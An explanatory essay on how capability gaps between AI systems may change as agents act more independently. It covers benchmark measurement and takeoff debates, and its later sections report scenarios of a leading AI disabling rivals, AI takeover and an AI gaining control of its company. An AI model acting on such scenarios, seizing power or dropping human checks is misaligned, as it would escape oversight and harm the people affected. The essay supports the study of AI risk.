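# How capability differences between AI systems might change as the systems act more independently

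## What counts as a capability difference, and what counts as autonomy

AI systems differ in what they can do, so one model may complete most of a set of programming tasks while another completes few. Developers, customers and governments all track which systems are ahead. For most of the history of chatbots, a person read each answer before it had any effect. People now give longer jobs to agents, which are AI models that use tools to take actions over many steps toward a goal. An agent can write and run code for half an hour while its user does something else. Nobody yet knows whether this independence makes the differences between systems larger, smaller or different in kind. Some people expect the leading systems to pull further ahead, some expect the others to keep up, and some think money, access and permissions will matter more than the model.

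How capability differences change with autonomy matters for catastrophic risk, because a world with one dominant system can go wrong in different ways from a world of near-equals. If one system is far ahead, no other system is strong enough to check it, and much depends on how it behaves and who controls it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough to let one project dominate all others a decisive strategic advantage. Among many systems of similar strength, a single failure need not be catastrophic, but there are more places for a failure to start, more people with a strong system to misuse, and constant pressure on every owner to drop the checks that slow the work down. The change also matters for safety testing, because if the gap between two systems appears only when they work without help, an evaluation under close human supervision will understate it.

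A lead in AI may also help produce the next one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent the late summer and autumn of 2026 examining internal data at the developer Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that using AI in the work probably explained most of the acceleration. The estimate covers only Anthropic, and its rivals may have sped up just as much.

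### Three units for one gap

A capability gap is the difference in measured performance between two AI systems. Capability spread is how widely measured performance varies across a whole group of systems. The gap between the top two systems can close while the spread grows, if the rest of the group falls further behind. Researchers usually state a gap in index points, in months, or as a ratio of task lengths.

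The best-known index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI. Single benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of test questions or tasks, wear out: once most models score near 100%, the benchmark no longer separates them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out a way round this, which is to "stitch" many benchmarks together through the models that have taken more than one of them. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams:

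expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three together from benchmark scores alone, then rescales the results so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 is at 150.

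An ECI point therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in performance. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. Models at 140 and 150 should score 39% and 59% on WeirdML, but 25% and 72% on ARC-AGI. The same ten-point difference in ECI thus produces a gap of 20 percentage points on one test and 47 on the other. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer-science research tasks, adapts Epoch's method but uses a fixed unit, different from ECI's, in which ten points equal one logit, an increase that multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

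A time lag is the number of months between a leader reaching a measured level and a follower reaching it. Epoch AI uses it to compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, and the average gap was eight points. The lag would have been six months if Epoch had required the open model's score to be strictly higher, so a quoted lag should come with its rule for catching up. Eight points is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

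METR states capability as a length of task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 software and research tasks, from seconds to many hours long, and timed skilled people on most of them, in more than 800 attempts. They ran each AI agent about eight times per task and fitted this curve:

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in Epoch's formula, t is the time people needed for the task, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the agent's time horizon, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the work is for a person, and the agent's own running time may be quite different. When Kwa and colleagues required 80% success instead of 50%, horizons were four to six times shorter.

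METR tests a model inside a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The ratio between two models' horizons therefore depends on the harness as well as the models, and it can change when the software does. When METR switched its evaluation infrastructure, it ran several models on the same tasks under both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon 2.4 times that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the old software and 1.6 times under the new. The error margins are wide enough that this shift could be due to chance, and METR found a statistically significant effect only for two other models, GPT-4o and o3.

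Suppose, with invented figures, that a leader gains one index point a month and a follower trails by six months, so the gap is six points. Progress at the front then doubles to two points a month, and the follower cuts its lag to four months. The gap is now eight points, so the follower is closer in months but further behind in points. Epoch AI observed that five ECI points roughly matched a doubling of METR's horizon when the index launched. On that conversion, the ratio between the two systems' horizons has also grown, from about 2.3 to about 3. The assumed speedup is realistic, because Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. A follower that stayed the same number of months behind throughout would have seen its gap in points nearly double.

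A gap can also stay the same as a ratio while growing as a plain difference. If two systems' horizons go from one and two hours to ten and twenty, the ratio is unchanged, but the difference has grown from one hour of work to ten. Which unit to use depends on what one wants to know. Months are useful to a government asking how long it has before a dangerous ability becomes common, while success rates on a particular job are useful to someone asking which of two agents would do it better today.

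A tenfold ratio between the time horizons of two weak systems may be a smaller capability gap than the same ratio between two strong ones. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises as human time goes from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

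METR (2026) says that its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Time horizons also vary by kind of work, and are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI and Google data that the tasks AI can handle in those companies' real research work are far shorter than benchmark horizons suggest.

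METR has been trying to close that distance. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents its latest capability evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. A task that every system fails can't be used to measure differences between them.

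### Three senses of autonomy

Autonomy is how much a system does without human help or approval. It includes how long the system works unassisted, the share of decisions it makes without anyone else's approval, and the resources it controls, such as money, computing power and account permissions. A system can rank high on one of these measures and low on another. For example, a program that monitors a server may run for weeks while deciding almost nothing, and a trading agent may control a large sum of money even if it runs for only a second.

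Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work, by way of the levels of driving automation that the car industry uses. For AI agents the TrustX framework adopts the scale of Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, who define each level by the role left to the user:

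| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request; may suggest actions but waits for approval | Plans and directs all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and carries out its share of the tasks alongside the user | Edits the plan, divides the work, takes over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads planning and execution over long periods; asks for expertise and preferences | Gives feedback, requests changes, pauses the agent |
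| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets a blocker or a consequential action | Approves, rejects, supplies passwords |
| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision and works round obstacles by itself | Reads the logs; can press an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels of autonomy with the same model, the same tools and the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the agent suggests search queries while the user does the research. At level 4, it chooses a format for the report and asks the user to confirm. At level 5, it delivers a finished report. The agent's ability is the same at every level. Their main claim is that developers can choose a system's level of autonomy separately from its capability.

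That separation makes the scale useful for comparing systems. An older scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets beside it, has levels of autonomy that correlate with levels of generality, and a scale of that sort makes it hard to hold ability steady while autonomy varies. (The vocabularies also clash. The "consultant" is the AI on Morris's level 2 and the human on Feng's level 3.)

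Feng and colleagues' five-level autonomy scale leaves out resources. They treat an agent's range of tools as "agency", a separate property from autonomy. In their terms, an agent that works all day without supervision but can only call a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has low autonomy and high agency. Counting resources as part of autonomy therefore requires a second measure alongside the five levels.

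Levels describe how developers design an agent, and the fullest figures on how people use one come from Anthropic. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it stops, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. They didn't jump when new models came out, which suggests that better models were only part of the cause. New users let the agent run without approving its actions in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions behind them. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they had moved from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed.

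The same researchers had Claude rate nearly a million individual tool calls by Anthropic's customers for autonomy, from 1 (following explicit instructions) to 10 (operating independently). About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. This analysis is the closest the study comes to measuring what agents control, but it falls well short because Anthropic sees only single actions in this data, cannot always distinguish a real trade from a simulated one, and relies on its own model for the ratings.

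Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures the share of decisions made by users and by Claude in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and about 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). An agent can therefore have much more autonomy over how to write the code than over what the code is for. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and about sixteen in sessions where Claude made most of the planning decisions.

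### The difference of differences

To find out whether autonomy changes a capability gap, take the gap between a strong and a weak system at high autonomy and subtract their gap at low autonomy. A positive result means that independence widens the gap, a negative result that it narrows it. An invented example:

| | With human checks | Without human checks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong system | 90% success | 70% success | 20 points |
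| Weak system | 80% success | 40% success | 40 points |
| Gap | 10 points | 30 points | |

The gap grows from 10 to 30 percentage points, so the difference of differences is 20. The right-hand column also gives 20, because human checks added 40 points for the weak system and only 20 for the strong one. People had been making up for the weak system's mistakes, which had hidden part of its weakness.

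The choice of unit matters here as well. With checks, the weak system fails twice as often as the strong one (20% against 10%), and without checks it still fails twice as often (60% against 30%). Someone who compares failure rates as a ratio would conclude that autonomy didn't change the gap between the systems. But measured by the odds of success, the strong system's advantage rises from 2.25 times to 3.5 times. Researchers do best to choose the unit before they see the results.

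Success rates can also mislead because the gap between two models depends on how hard the test is. Under Epoch's formula with the ARC-AGI slope, two models rated 140 and 150 have expected scores 9 percentage points apart on a test of difficulty 130, 48 points apart at difficulty 145, and 9 points apart again at difficulty 160, where both models fail nearly everything. If taking away human help does nothing except make every task harder, the gap in success rates will widen and then shrink, while the underlying difference between the models stays at ten points. A study needs to test several levels of difficulty to distinguish this from a real effect of autonomy on the gap.

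The test needs four measurements, two models each at low and high autonomy, and most published work supplies only two. A leaderboard of agents that all work alone shows the gap at high autonomy but not the gap at low autonomy. METR's horizons have this limitation, since every agent in the comparison works without human help. An experiment that removes the checks from one model measures how much that model loses, but not how the gap between two models changes. An experiment that lengthens the task also makes it harder. A ten-hour job is harder than a one-hour job even with a supervisor at hand, so a gap that opens on longer work may have nothing to do with the supervisor's absence.

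Usage data have the opposite problem, because too much changes at once. Anthropic reported that Claude Code's success rate on internal users' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Better models, better software and more practised users could each explain part of that change. Autonomy also varies with users' expertise. According to Anthropic, experts set off about twelve actions per prompt and novices about five, and experts' sessions succeed more often. A simple comparison of sessions with more and less autonomy would therefore partly measure differences between users.

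The closest published design is the "assisted evaluation" that Feng and colleagues propose. An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses a chosen pass mark, a user helps, at first only by approving or rejecting actions, then by giving advice, and so on down the levels of autonomy until the agent passes. This varies the human involvement while keeping the agent the same, which is half of what the test requires. The procedure stops at the first pass, so it yields a level of autonomy but no success rates for the rounds it skips. To meet the full test, researchers would have to run every round on at least two agents, with the same tasks, harness and helper, and record the success rate each time.

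## The case that gaps will widen

Nobody has run that experiment on AI systems doing AI research with little human help, the kind of autonomy that matters most to people who expect gaps to widen. Their case relies instead on a feedback loop. A system that can improve AI can help build its own successor, which does that job better, so the project that starts first stays one generation ahead.

### Machines that design better machines

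In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers often drop that condition. Good was comparing machines with people, and he did not address what would happen to a second project a few months behind the first.

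*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the runner-up much more attention. It returns to his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, and opens with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average, and dies out if it leads to fewer. In the Chicago reactor the average was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, from the decay of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought the average to 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

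For AI, k is the return on intelligence that a system reinvests in improving intelligence. If k is too low, each improvement yields a smaller one and progress peters out. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, which is roughly the view Yudkowsky attributes to Hanson. If k is well above 1 and the system can reinvest quickly, one system may get far ahead of everything else.

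If a person has to review every improvement before an AI system can use it, the reviews limit how fast the cycle of self-improvement can run, however large each improvement is. Yudkowsky thinks a project that makes its AI prove each change to itself safe would probably face a long delay, and could lose to less careful rivals even if it had better hardware or cleverer researchers. If he is right, autonomy would be a cause of capability gaps, because developers could get ahead by dropping the checks.

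A fast-improving leader leaves its rivals behind only if its improvements don't spread to them. When Yudkowsky wrote, China was growing at about 8% a year, against 3% for Australia, because it could cheaply import knowledge that richer countries already had. Chimpanzees fell further and further behind humans because our ancestors' useful genes never entered the chimpanzee gene pool. Improvements would also fail to spread between AI projects if there were few projects, they kept their research secret, and their systems differed so much that one project's improvements were useless to another. Under those conditions, he argues, a lead of only seven days could grow into a "technological gulf", and the leading AI could shut down its competitors or restrict their growth.

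In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky asked what happens to an 18-month doubling of computing power once the computers are doing the research, and said the answer should be more than a shorter doubling time. A simple model shows how a one-week lead could become a large difference in speed. Suppose computer speed doubles after every 18 months of researchers' thinking time, and the researchers are programs running on the newest chips. The first doubling takes 18 months. The second takes 9, because the researchers now think twice as fast, the third takes 4.5, and the series converges on a date three years from the start. Speed is then inversely proportional to the time left before that date. If a follower stays seven days behind, the leader is less than 1% faster at the beginning, twice as fast with a week to go, and eight times as fast with a day to go. Most of the advantage comes late, though physical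 limits would stop any real system before the end of the curve.

Hanson wasn't persuaded. He complained that Yudkowsky wanted people to believe new and untested theories, whereas growth economists had spent decades checking theirs against data. Yudkowsky had also pointed out that evolution produced human intelligence with a brain only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but Hanson thought this was far too little evidence to show that returns on intelligence don't diminish. Yudkowsky replied that in Hanson's own growth model, AI labour became cheaper over time but never thought faster than a person. Yudkowsky was right that such a model can't be used to predict what faster minds would do. But he relies most on his own estimate of the returns, which had very little data behind it. He argues that if the returns are high enough, the first project wins regardless of how many rivals it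 has or how openly they publish.

Yudkowsky's evidence that improvements don't spread has held up less well. In 2008, he pointed out that AI programs shared very little of what they had learned, but nearly all of today's leading language models use the same basic design, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. By 2013, Yudkowsky had conceded some of the point because open-source chess programs had improved faster by sharing their algorithms, though he still expected a single project to pull away.

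### Takeoff length against lag

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that the leading AI project will gain a decisive strategic advantage if the takeoff, the climb from roughly human ability to far beyond it, is short enough compared with the project's lead over the second. The leading project might still be too cautious or too ethical to use that advantage.

Bostrom found that lags between competing projects in past technology races were typically a few months to a few years. The Soviet atomic bomb, for example, came four years after the American one. If an AI takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will therefore almost certainly finish before the second one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will advance together and none will get far enough ahead to dominate. The outcome is harder to predict if the takeoff lasts months or a few years, because that is about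 as long as the typical lag.

In his example, the takeoff lasts one year. The leader needs nine months to reach the "crossover", a threshold of autonomy as well as ability, after which the system does most of the work of improving itself. The leader reaches superintelligence three months later. A rival six months behind reaches the crossover in month 15, when the leader has already been superintelligent for three months.

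### A gradual takeoff with a fixed lag

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, argued in 2019 that a slower takeoff could also produce a decisive strategic advantage. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he later improved the argument and retracted an important part of it. He starts from the picture sceptics prefer, in which AI resembles the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed.

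He suggests that for much of history, a country thirty years ahead of its rivals in technology couldn't have conquered them all, but that since the Industrial Revolution it probably could have. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about a decade. If the lead needed for conquest shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up, thirty years becomes between four months and three years. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology today, so a project might only have to keep the lead it already had.

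The same idea gives a formula for time horizons. Let the leader's horizon double every D months, starting from h₀:

leader's horizon at time t = h₀ × 2^(t/D)

A follower with a lag of L months has the horizon that the leader had L months ago:

follower's horizon at time t = h₀ × 2^((t − L)/D)

Divide the first by the second, and the ratio between them is 2^(L/D). Only the lag and the doubling time matter. For a lag of four months, which is Epoch AI's average for open-weight models, the results are:

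| Doubling time | Leader's horizon divided by follower's | If the follower's horizon is 10 hours, the leader's is | Lag that would hold the ratio at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 1.5 | 15 hours | 4 months |
| 4 months | 2 | 20 hours | 2.3 months |
| 1 month | 16 | 160 hours | 17 days |

Kwa and colleagues found that AI agents' time horizon, the length of the tasks they can complete, doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The doubling time would be closer to four months if horizons had sped up as much as Epoch AI's index did after April 2024. If, hypothetically, it fell to one month in a period when AI did most of the research on AI, a four-month lag would separate an agent that can do about a day's work from one that can do a month's.

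### What the argument needs

The formula holds the lag constant while everything else speeds up, which assumes that the follower gets no faster at copying or rediscovering what the leader knows. The argument also assumes that a longer time horizon means more power in the world. It depends most on the follower's speed of copying, because if that rises along with the pace of research, the lag shrinks and the gap need not widen.

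Kokotajlo came to the same conclusion about his own argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he writes that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If every project relies only on its own discoveries, the lead in time stays fixed. He compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they are still three seconds apart at the top. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, however, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the lead grows slightly in distance but shrinks dramatically in time.

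The difference is large when measured in horizons. If horizons double every seven months and one project trails another by four months, the leader's horizon is about 1.5 times as long. If progress then becomes seven times faster, but each project speeds up only when its own research reaches that stage, the lag remains four months and the ratio rises to 16. If the speedup comes from something both projects share, such as published methods or better chips, they accelerate on the same day, so the ratio stays at about 1.5 and the lag drops to 17 days. Kokotajlo judged that a project responsible for only a small fraction of general progress would find it almost as hard to keep a three-year lead through such a takeoff as to turn a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

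The strongest remaining version of Kokotajlo's argument therefore assumes that the leader produces much of the progress itself. He guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, though he didn't derive the number. Autonomous research could raise a leader's share towards that level, because a developer can put many copies of its best model to work before any outsider has access to it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that once AI systems matched the research effort of all human researchers, their effort would keep growing at least 25-fold a year on current trends. The world's total research effort now grows by less than 5% a year. If most of the new effort belonged to the leading company, that company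 would also get most of the resulting acceleration.

Copying could also fail to keep pace because much of it, including leaks, spying and hiring away staff, depends on people and their organisations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues more generally that if every process in history ran ten times faster, the same events would happen sooner, but that technology can accelerate while human decisions and institutions don't. The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb four years after the United States. If everything had run ten times faster, the lag would have been about five months and the balance between the two countries much the same. If only American research had sped up and Soviet copying had still taken four years, the Soviet Union of 1949 would have faced something like the American arsenal of the mid-1980s. Kokotajlo agreed with a commenter that this effect makes a decisive lead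 more likely than in earlier accelerations, but he wasn't sure it was enough to cancel the automatic shrinking. Stealing a finished AI model is also much quicker than rebuilding a weapon from stolen drawings, since the thief only has to copy a file.

The length of the tasks an AI system can complete is only loosely related to its power. A sixteenfold ratio in task length might mean a small advantage in a war or a market, or an enormous one, and Fithian's reanalysis suggests that even on METR's own tasks, the same ratio can correspond to gaps of different sizes. An army sent back thirty years would soon run out of fuel and spare parts, because its advantage depended on an economy that could supply them. Another commenter asked Kokotajlo whether domination should depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. He answered "maybe", and called his model "a bit janky". If it depends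 on the lead in ideas, a leader's lead in time could shrink from four months to 17 days without any loss of power relative to its rivals.

### The view in 2025 and 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applied the argument to countries in a January 2025 essay on export controls. He wrote that if China couldn't get enough advanced chips, only the United States and its allies might have the strongest models, and that they might turn a temporary lead into a durable one because AI can help make better AI. The export controls he argued for would also hold back his company's Chinese competitors.

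Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that which country leads depends on which part of AI development is automated. AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or, together with robots, build more chip factories. Software would probably come first and improve fastest, since training a new leading model takes about three months and building a chip factory takes years. If better software alone were enough for runaway progress, it would most likely happen first in the United States, and power would go to the owners of chips and algorithms. If progress also depended on new chip designs, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would play a larger role. If it depended on building factories, China and the Gulf states might play a larger role.

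Forethought puts the chance that software progress would accelerate on its own at about 50%, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation. Progress accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles the output, a condition close to Yudkowsky's k. The central estimate is 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so the evidence is consistent with progress either slowing or accelerating.

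Under the same estimates, a fixed lag could become decisive. Forethought guesses that software could become about a trillion times more efficient before it hits physical limits, or roughly forty doublings. It puts the theoretical top speed of progress at about one doubling a day. A leader at that speed would reach the limits in about forty days, before a rival four months behind had begun. This can't happen while each new model takes three months to train. Even if it did happen, the leader would run out of improvements and the rival would catch up a few months later. The gap becomes permanent only if the leader uses those months to stop its rivals, which is why Yudkowsky and Bostrom both describe the winner disabling its competitors.

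Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists among the main dangers a takeover by AI itself and a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence. It recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries before any one group gets too far ahead.

Kokotajlo still expects AI to concentrate power, but conquest by the leading project is no longer his main concern. By the time he wrote *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he was thinking more about points of no return, and about a company gaining control of its own government through lobbying and activism, perhaps after its AI systems had gained control of the company. In *AI 2027*, a scenario he published with four co-authors in 2025, an American company automates its research and China steals one of its models in response. His later roadmap, *AI 2040*, is a plan for delaying superintelligence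 in which the United States and China are extremely open with each other about their AI research, so that neither feels it has to race. That openness would probably also make it harder for either country to keep a secret lead.

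## The case that followers will keep up

Robin Hanson doubts that any project, secret or not, could build a decisive lead. He expects AI to improve through many small innovations, which people make in different places and copy from one another. Growth could still be very fast, but the whole industry would speed up together.

### Many small innovations

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and a 2011 live debate. Hanson distinguishes a system's architecture (its few most basic design features) from its content (the many separable pieces of knowledge and skill in it). He argues that if most progress is in content, and developers follow common standards, each firm can use much of what the others add. One project would leap ahead only if it found a dense series of powerful architectural insights, each improving its system enough to find the next.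 Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, and Hanson thought even that was nowhere near enough.

He relies mostly on research on innovation, which he thinks shows that most value comes from many small improvements. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he added that academic progress, measured by citations per paper, isn't concentrated in a few big advances in any field. He also thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which looks much too late given the growth of AI agents' time horizons. But even if small innovations come quickly, it is still hard for one firm to keep them from its competitors.

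Hanson also looked at the three times growth sped up suddenly and permanently, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Chimpanzees couldn't copy human culture, so they gained nothing from it, whereas latecomers to farming and industry still made large gains. He infers that the benefits have spread more evenly each time because information became easier to copy. Three cases are weak evidence of a trend, and he offers it only as a weak guide.

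His view of AI itself has proved partly right. In 2008 he called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture, and he had hopes for Cyc, a project to write out common-sense knowledge for computers. Today's language models instead learned from enormous amounts of largely raw text, using a fairly simple architecture. But he was right that AI would need a vast amount of content. Much of the text used for training was public, so followers could train on it too.

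Hanson listed 15 factors that affect how far ahead the best firm in a competition gets. Leaks and shared standards narrow the gaps between firms, while gaps widen if winning once makes it easier to win again. Adding competitors reduces the leader's margin over the second-best firm but increases its margin over the average firm.

Ordinary industry supports Hanson less than it first seems to, because although better firms don't quickly take over, worse firms can go years without copying what they do. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky raised the argument that whoever sold digital workers that ran 10% faster would soon control the whole market, but he conceded that real markets don't work that way. He cited a study in which some factories were five times as productive as others and the worst took ten years to go out of business.

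### A slightly weaker system comes first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that before anyone has an incredibly capable AI, someone will have a slightly worse one that is already transforming the world. On that basis, he predicted that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% annual growth, output takes more than twenty years to double.

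Part of the argument is that if a project could raise enough money to train a system able to take over the world, somebody could have made enormous profits six months earlier by spending half as much on a weaker one. Somebody probably would have, so the stronger system would arrive in a world that already had powerful AI. A project could leap ahead of everyone only if adding some missing ingredient turned a nearly useless AI into an overwhelming one.

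Humans might seem to have had such an ingredient, since their brains are similar to chimpanzees' but they have achieved far more. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for the ability to build technology, so that ability could jump as a side effect of other changes. AI developers, by contrast, are directly trying to make systems useful. If a general ability to learn and reason makes a system more useful, they will build it in as early as they can, even in a crude form.

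Yudkowsky replied that gradual changes can have abrupt effects, as when the chain reaction in a reactor begins to sustain itself. AI agents' time horizons have so far grown without such an abrupt change, which favours Christiano's view. But humans still direct AI research, and Yudkowsky expects the abrupt change to come when AI can improve itself.

Christiano's argument also leaves open who owns the slightly weaker system. If one company builds every version, everyone else can fall behind even when progress is perfectly smooth. Followers keep up only if they get the weaker system, learn what its makers learned, or build something as good themselves.

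### Renting the model that builds the next one

The economist Parker Whitfill questioned Amodei's argument for a durable American lead by describing how a follower might catch up as a customer of the leader. In his example, OpenAI uses GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A rival then uses GPT-8 to train GPT-9, and now has the best model without having spent anything on developing GPT-7 or GPT-8.

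Suppose, with invented figures, that each generation costs $10 billion to develop. OpenAI has spent $20 billion getting from GPT-6 to GPT-8. A rival that uses GPT-8 to develop a model at GPT-9's level would pay $10 billion plus usage fees. A follower loses less by having missed the earlier generations when each model contributes more to the next.

The example overstates the follower's chances. OpenAI had GPT-8 before any customer did, so it should finish its own GPT-9 first unless the rival spends its savings on more computing power. Renting GPT-8 also doesn't give the rival the chips or training data for GPT-9. But Whitfill is right that the feedback loop protects a lead only if the leader can keep its rivals from using the same loop. He asks how OpenAI could legally or technically stop GPT-8 from helping competitors.

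### How capability spreads

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing what the leader knows:

follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

Here δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. Gan sets it at about 0.106, and in that version copying accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Gan chose both numbers to fit a scenario by the AI Futures Project, rather than measuring them. In that scenario, the follower starts six months behind and would need a year to catch a leader that stopped advancing.

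A simplified version shows how fast copying has to be. Let the leader advance at a steady speed v and the follower's own research at a slower speed r. The gap stops growing once copying makes up the difference, which happens when δ × gap = v − r. Dividing the gap by the leader's speed gives the lag:

lag in months = (1 − r/v) / δ

With Gan's value of δ, a follower that does no research of its own settles 9.4 months behind, and one whose research is half as fast as the leader's settles 4.7 months behind. If both firms' research becomes ten times faster, δ must also rise tenfold to keep the capability gap from growing.

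Some catching up may not involve copying. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that developers improve most in the capabilities where they lag. If they were learning from whoever was ahead, one might expect a stronger rival to predict a better successor, but the study finds no evidence of this among models that start from the same level. Diminishing returns could also explain the pattern, since a weak skill may be easier to improve than a strong one, though the data can't settle the cause. Catch-up due to diminishing returns would need no leaks, but it would disappear if AI research reached the point where each improvement made the next one easier.

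Published methods are available to every developer as soon as they appear. Papers often leave out details that make a method work, but a follower with enough computing power could have its agents recover them by running the experiments. However, autonomous research would probably also lead firms to publish less. Employers have a reason to let human researchers publish because the researchers want credit for their discoveries, but they wouldn't need to offer AI agents that incentive. Yudkowsky said that competitors also share less when they think they are racing for a single prize.

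Employees who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them. Users of Anthropic's coding agent mostly decide what to do and leave the agent to work out how. If AI research is divided the same way, a researcher who leaves will know which projects worked but few of the details. That could still save a rival months, because its own agents could work out the details once they knew which projects to pursue. If agents chose the projects too, people would have much less to take with them.

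Access to a leader's model becomes more valuable to followers as the model becomes more autonomous. A follower's researchers can get advice from a chatbot, but an agent that runs experiments for a week does part of their work. Leaders can forbid customers to build competing models, but the ban is hard to enforce because speeding up a follower's training code looks much like speeding up a bank's. Longer tasks should make enforcement easier, since an agent that works in a company's code for a week gives the leader far more evidence of what the company is building. They also put the follower's secrets at risk, because it has to send them through the leader's servers.

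A follower can also train its own model to imitate a rival's outputs. OpenAI has claimed that the Chinese developer DeepSeek did this. OpenAI hides the full text that its reasoning models generate while working through a problem, so that competitors can't train on it. An agent that works on a customer's computers leaves a record of the commands it ran, which could teach another model how to do a long job. But an agent that works on the developer's servers and delivers only a finished program reveals much less. Long tasks also cost more to run, so a follower gets fewer examples for its money.

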